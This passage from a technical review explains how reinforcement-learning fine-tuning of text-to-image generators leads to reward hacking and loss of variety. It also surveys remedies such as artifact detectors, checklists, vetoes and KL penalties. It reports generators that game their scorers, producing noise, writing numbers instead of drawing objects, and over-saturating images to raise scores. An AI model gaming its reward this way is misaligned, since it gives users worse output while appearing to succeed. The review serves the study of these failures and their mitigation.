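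Defaulting to White subjects is harder to defend. A prompt for a doctor doesn't specify a race, and none of the preference collections asked users whether they wanted the doctor to be White. HPSv2 and ImageReward also ranked White subjects highest for negative prompts such as "dishonest", so the pattern isn't simply a preference for flattering images. Even if most users did prefer White subjects, that wouldn't be enough to justify the default, because the images also affect people who never chose them. Mannering and colleagues cite research that links exposure to idealised faces with body dissatisfaction.

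To test directly whether people want a popular look as the default, researchers would ask those who wrote plain prompts to choose between that look and a plainer one of equal technical quality. Pick-a-Pic and Arena collect votes from the people who wrote the prompts, but the two images usually differ in quality as well as look. Those votes can show which image users preferred, but not whether they wanted its look or accepted it to get a better picture.

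## What goes wrong when training rewards only surface qualities

Training against a biased score can change how faces look. It can also make the images worse while their scores rise, which is the reward hacking mentioned earlier.

A reward model learns to favour whatever separated winners from losers in its data, such as the stronger colours of HPDv2's winners. It barely penalises a fault that rarely decided a vote, even if people would strongly dislike seeing that fault in every picture. Training the generator then pushes the rewarded features beyond the range where they correlated with quality, and other qualities can get worse without lowering the score.

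Suppose real quality depends on colour saturation s as 6s − 3s², which peaks at s = 1. People voted only on images with saturation below 0.5, where quality is still rising, so the reward model fits a straight line, 4.5s. The saturation of the untuned generator's images follows a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. By the earlier formula for the best generator, training raises the mean by 4.5 × 0.1² / β, where a smaller β lets the generator move further from the reference model.

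| | Untuned | β = 0.075 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average saturation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Average score | 1.35 | 4.05 | 9.45 |
| Average real quality | 1.50 | 2.94 | −0.66 |

Moderate training nearly doubles image quality here. A weaker limit more than doubles the score again, but leaves the images worse than they were before training.

Researchers saw extreme versions of this early on. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a generator rewarded for images that are hard to compress produced pure noise. Another, rewarded when a vision-language model judged that it had drawn the requested number of animals, learned to write the number in the picture instead. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024), two older training methods that maximised an aesthetic score produced images with much the same style, background and sunlight. According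 to the 2023 paper, there was no known general way to prevent such failures, and Lamba and colleagues still listed the problem as open in 2026.

### What each reward did to Janus-Pro

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator against different rewards and compared the damage each one caused. The generator, Janus-Pro, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes words, so the results aren't specific to diffusion models. Each run of online reinforcement learning lasted about 3,000 steps.

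With HPSv2 as the reward, the images became vivid and over-saturated. HPSv2 and a separate aesthetic score both rose, while scores for composition and prompt faithfulness fell. Shortly after step 1,200, the run's scores began to collapse. Training on an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are in the picture, instead produced plain scenes centred on the objects, and scores for aesthetics, human preference and technical quality fell. A reward from a multimodal model that scored how well the image matched the prompt led to similarly plain pictures. Combining HPSv2 with the object detector made training more stable, but the colours were still too strong.

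All four settings produced malformed objects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean and one visibly faulty image for the same prompt. The table shows how often several scorers gave the clean image the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half right.

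| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| New artifact detector | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With this many pairs, HPSv2's 53% accuracy is indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, so training on it could encourage faults. The object detector was right 78% of the time when it scored the two images differently, but it usually gave them the same score, and a tie gives the generator no extra reward for drawing the object properly.

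The new detector required no network training. Hong and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL whether an image contained unrealistic artifacts, and used its probabilities for the two answers as a score:

score = P(no) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They then improved the question automatically with about 200 example images. In each round, a program collected images the model had misjudged, had a language model rewrite the question based on those errors, and kept the best versions. The final question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate surrealism. The 80% is a fair estimate only if none of the example images came from the 202 test pairs.

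#### Adding the detector to training

The next table shows the effect of adding the artifact detector to the other rewards. GPT-4o scored the images from 0 to 1. Janus-Pro 1B and 7B are two sizes of the same model.

| Reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B | Match to prompt, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
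| HPSv2 + artifact detector | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |
| Object detector | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.544 | 0.445 |
| Object detector + artifact detector | 0.555 | 0.630 | 0.547 | 0.447 |
| HPSv2 + object detector | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.676 | 0.478 |
| All three | 0.577 | 0.647 | 0.588 | 0.478 |

HPSv2 raised the larger model's aesthetic score but lowered its realism, which is a clear case of reward hacking. Adding the artifact detector more than reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the aesthetic gain, probably because the colours became calmer. On the smaller model, every reward improved realism, so its malformed objects may be faults that training failed to fix rather than ones it caused.

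GPT-4o may not judge this problem reliably, since Parthasarathy and colleagues found that it could barely tell possible human poses from impossible ones. Some of the measured gain in realism may come from better colour and lighting instead of better-formed bodies, and these results include no human ratings to separate the two.

### Arena's experiment with preference reward alone

Ban and colleagues tested for the same problem in two much stronger generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. Their reward model was trained on the roughly five million Arena votes described earlier, so a shortage of votes is unlikely to explain what went wrong. Training ran for 150 updates, each using 48 prompts with 24 images per prompt. They compared each tuned generator with its base model every 30 updates and reported the best of the five checkpoints.

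The table shows win rates over the base model on 1,000 prompts, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4. Each FLUX.2-dev figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

| Reward | FLUX.2-dev, Gemini | FLUX.2-dev, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram-4, Gemini | Ideogram-4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena votes only | 0.507 | 0.417 | 0.266 | 0.285 |
| PickScore only | 0.461 | 0.517 | 0.334 | 0.403 |
| Faithfulness checklist only | 0.366 | 0.367 | – | – |
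| Arena votes and faithfulness | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.401 | 0.579 |
| Arena votes, faithfulness and constraints | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.553 | 0.623 |

With the preference reward alone, FLUX.2-dev was level with its base model according to Gemini and clearly worse according to GPT-5.4. Ideogram-4 lost about three in four comparisons with its base model according to both judges, even though the team had added a reward for correct text to all its runs because training had damaged its lettering. Ideogram-4 was the better generator before training, which may be why its quality fell further.

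The reward kept rising throughout the FLUX.2-dev runs, but when Gemini judged prompt faithfulness separately, the tuned generator won fewer than half the comparisons, and its win rate fell as training continued. On aesthetics, the run trained on Arena's votes stayed level with or ahead of the base model. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single preference score, which lets gains in beauty make up for missing content. Beauty is easier to improve, so the generator can raise its score while leaving out more of what the user requested.

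Rewarding faithfulness alone was no better. It washed out detail, and FLUX.2-dev won only 37% of comparisons.

### Checklists and vetoes

The faithfulness reward is the share of "yes" answers on a checklist made for each prompt. Before training, a language model divides the prompt into yes-or-no questions, 18 on average, and records which questions depend on others. During training, the vision-language model Qwen3.6-27B answers them for each image. The prompt for the colouring page with moons, skulls, cassettes and keys has 16 questions. If the image contains no skulls, the questions about whether the skulls are tiny and whether they belong to the mandala also count as "no", so an otherwise perfect image scores 13/16, or 0.81.

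A checklist of required content can encourage clutter. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on votes and faithfulness added a solid wooden horse on the table, which made the toys easier to recognise but contradicted the prompt. Ban and colleagues therefore wrote a second checklist of constraints, such as a plain background and no unrequested objects.

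The constraints apply only when a language model classifies the prompt as strict, which it did for 3,140 of the 10,000 training prompts. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention. Applying the constraints to every prompt flattened harmless background detail and gave a win rate of 0.605, compared with 0.642 when they applied only to strict prompts. In a check of 400 prompts, the classifier and two of the paper's authors agreed 89.5% of the time.

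Training subtracts the batch average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to put the rewards on a common scale, then uses the sum of the results with equal weights.

#### Faults that remained

The 0.642 run still exploited the reward in its own ways. The researchers audited 205 failures of its best checkpoint and found two recurring patterns. Some images contained garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of letters on a napkin. Others drifted towards photorealism, even when the prompt named an illustrator's style.

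The team built a detector for each pattern. The text detector examines one image at a time, but it is hard to decide from a single image whether it is too photographic, so the style detector compares it with the base model's image for the same prompt. Both detectors apply only where the fault would conflict with the prompt. A detected fault vetoes any positive preference reward:

adjusted preference reward = z − v · max(z, 0)

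Here z is the rescaled preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. If an image has garbled text, a preference reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while a reward of −0.5 stays the same. A clean image gets no bonus. If the detectors instead added points for clean images, a dull picture could offset a poor preference reward just by containing no text.

| Use of the detectors on FLUX.2-dev | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
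|---|---|---|
| No detectors | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| Added reward | 0.526 | 0.473 |
| Veto | 0.635 | 0.567 |
| Veto, applied to every prompt | 0.559 | 0.500 |
| Merged model | 0.660 | 0.572 |

The veto did much better than the added reward, but no better than leaving the detectors out. These results show the risk of adding rewards more than they show that vetoes help. The added reward had the same weight as the preference reward, and a smaller weight might have done less harm.

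The veto did change which comparisons the generator won. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3% without the detectors. The two versions also often failed on different prompts. The version without detectors clearly lost to the base model on 204 prompts and the version with the veto on 234, but only 92 of these prompts were shared by both. The merged model, made by averaging the weight changes from the two runs, had the highest win rate with both judges, though its lead was well within the margin of error by GPT-5.4's judgments.

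In live voting on Arena, the merged model also scored higher than its base model, FLUX.2-dev, with a rating of 1,202 against 1,133. That gain of 69 Elo points corresponds to winning about 60% of comparisons between the two. Each rating has a margin of 13 or 14 points, so the gain is well established. The version without detectors gained 12 points less, a difference that could be chance. Ideogram-4, trained with both checklists but no veto, gained about 20 points. These human votes support the full recipe. The evidence that preference reward alone fails comes only from the two model judges, and the researchers trained each version once.

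### Loss of variety

Preference training can also make a generator's images too similar, even if each one looks good. When β is zero, training maximises the average score alone, and the best solution is to make only the highest-scoring image for each prompt. Even a perfect reward model would have this effect, because it scores each image separately, regardless of how many similar ones the generator has made.

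In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained SD 3.5 Medium against PickScore with and without a KL penalty, which limits departure from the reference model. Without the penalty, different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. The penalty preserved variety, but training took longer and PickScore rose from 21.72 to 23.31 instead of 23.41, a gain about 6% smaller. Their four automatic quality scores didn't reveal the collapse because each, like PickScore, is computed on one image at a time. Liu and colleagues based the finding on example images rather than a measure of variety.

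Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured variety across different prompts. They wrote 3,200 prompts that specify kinds of faces, art styles, layouts or photographic tones, and trained FLUX.1 Dev with HPSv2.1 as the reward. In the table, higher numbers mean less variety in the face-similarity column but more variety in the last three columns.

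| Training | HPSv2.1 score | Similarity of faces | Style coverage | Spread of layouts | Variation in tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| DanceGRPO with CLIP added | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 |
| Flow-GRPO with CLIP added | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
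| Corrected score | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reached the highest score but lost three quarters of its style coverage. Each prompt specified what the image should look like, so the loss of variety also meant that the model followed prompts less faithfully. Some users who asked for a black-and-white picture would have got the usual glossy colours. On the GenEval composition test, accuracy fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

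The last row is the paper's own method, which corrects the reward model. HPSv2.1 scores an image by how closely its vector matches the prompt's vector. The researchers noticed that adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of an overly glossy picture. They replaced such hand-picked words with a learned shift of the prompt's vector. They kept the generator fixed while learning the shift, then trained the generator on the shifted score. The generator's images became more varied than before tuning. Flow-GRPO with CLIP had the same HPSv2.1 score and much less variety, so the correction did more than weaken the training.

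#### How much limit to set

The strength of the KL penalty, β, determines how much variety survives. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) varied it for two training methods, its own and Flow-GRPO. A stronger penalty kept more variety but lowered the scores for prompt faithfulness and human preference. The trade-off was similar for both methods, but the best setting differed, so a developer can't simply copy a value of β from another project.

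*GARDO* (2025) argues that a uniform penalty restricts the generator even where the reward is trustworthy. The reference model is mediocre, and staying close to it slows learning and limits exploration of new kinds of images. *GARDO* instead applies the penalty only where the reward is uncertain. This could reduce these drawbacks, but it depends on recognising uncertainty correctly, and reward models can agree while making the same mistake.

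### Bad data, a weak scorer or too much optimisation

Researchers disagree about the main cause of reward hacking. Chen, Deng and colleagues blame the data, arguing that DPO and reward models pass on the flaws in Pick-a-Pic's winning images, producing smooth surfaces and uniform styles. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, attribute it more to the scorer. They also argue that a good image of one subject can score much higher than a good image of another, so a single target score for all prompts pushes some images toward scores they can reach only by exploiting the scorer.

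The target in the loss that Ba and colleagues publish is a constant minus the score. The constant doesn't affect training, because changing it doesn't change the direction that raises the score. The problem is instead that nothing stops training on prompts whose images are already as good as they can get, which is a form of over-optimisation. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Suspected cause | Adding votes | Stopping early | Combining scorers |
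|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Helps only if the new votes are on better images | Limits the damage but teaches nothing better | Fails if the scorers learned from similar images |
| Weak scorer | Helps if the scorer becomes more accurate | Limits the damage | Helps if the scorers make different mistakes |
| Too much optimisation | Delays the damage | Prevents most of it | Delays the damage, but a limit is still necessary |

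#### Adding votes

Arena's preference-only runs are the best test of this remedy. Their reward model was trained on far more votes than PickScore, and on much newer images, but the resulting generators were no more reliable. On FLUX.2-dev, Gemini ranked the Arena version higher and GPT-5.4 ranked the PickScore version higher. On Ideogram-4, both judges ranked the Arena version lower. Old images and too few votes therefore can't be the whole problem. The earlier finding that win rate rose with more votes doesn't contradict this, because those runs also used the checklists.

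Reward hacking can occur even without human votes, so bad preference data is not always the cause. Liu and colleagues trained SD 3.5 Medium on a reward that used object detection to check counts, colours and positions. Without a KL penalty, GenEval accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.95, but technical quality on DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77. The reward measured composition reasonably well but did not measure anything else.

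#### Stopping early

Ba and colleagues' results from training on CLIP alone show why stopping early is attractive. The table gives the percentage change in each score since training began. HPS and HP both score human preference.

| Training steps | CLIP | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +3.40% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half the CLIP gain with very little drop in HP. The last 100 steps raised CLIP by less than one point and lowered HP by more than three. This pattern is consistent with over-optimisation, as in the saturation example.

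Stopping training early is not enough when the reward leaves out something important from the start. Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints, and the preference-only version of Ideogram-4 still lost badly. The earliest checkpoint came after about 35,000 generated images. A better one may have existed before that, but it would probably have been close to the base model.

Unlike stopping early, a KL penalty can preserve image quality without lowering the final reward. In Liu and colleagues' composition experiment, the versions with and without the penalty both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the DeQA image-quality score was 4.01 with the penalty and 2.77 without it. Image damage therefore depends more on how far the generator moves from the reference model than on how high the reward gets. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking with the penalty.

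#### Combining scorers

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that using several reward models together reduced overoptimization in language models, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

Combining rewards has had mixed results for images. In Chen, Hu and colleagues' experiments, adding CLIP to HPSv2.1 tripled Flow-GRPO's style coverage but slightly reduced DanceGRPO's. Ban and colleagues also tried a published recipe that combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP, with rewards for composition and text at some stages. After training with this recipe, FLUX.2-dev won 29% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 40% of those judged by GPT-5.4, worse than with PickScore alone.

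Ba and colleagues counted how often all four of their scorers rated the tuned generator's image above the untuned one's. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, this would happen on about 6% of prompts. It happened on 13.7% after training on HP alone, on 12.4% to 13.4% after training on each of four weighted sums of all the scorers, and on about 11% after merging separately trained models.

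Their own method reached 17.1%. For each prompt, it first makes 50 images and discards any image that another matches or beats on all four scorers and beats on at least one. Training then moves new images' scores towards those of the remaining images, so each prompt has its own target. GPT-4o also checks for early signs of collapse and removes the scorer responsible, and training continues in a final stage with the other scorers.

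The ablations favour the weak-scorer explanation over the one about targets. Prompt-specific targets alone achieved the joint improvement on only 7.4% of prompts. Letting GPT-4o remove weak scorers raised this to 14.9%, and the final stage produced the rest of the gain. The two remaining scorers, HP and ICT, had picked the human-preferred image about 88% of the time in the paper's tests, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. However, ICT and one of the two test sets came from the same team, and the scorers that guided the training also measured its success.

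Human experts provide a more independent check. They preferred the final model to the one trained on HP alone in 61% of comparisons, to the one trained on HPS alone in 74%, and to one of the models trained on a weighted sum in 80%. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 93, so each probably comes from about 93 comparisons and has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points. The experts didn't compare the other models with each other, but the results suggest that adding weak scorers to a strong one can be worse than using the strong one alone.

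The combinations that helped most added a measure of a quality that the original reward hardly measured. Hong and colleagues' artifact detector restored realism, and Arena's two checklists raised FLUX.2-dev's win rate from 0.507 to 0.642. Adding another general preference score is less likely to prevent malformed objects, since none of the existing scorers that Hong and colleagues tested scored the clean image higher more than 68% of the time.
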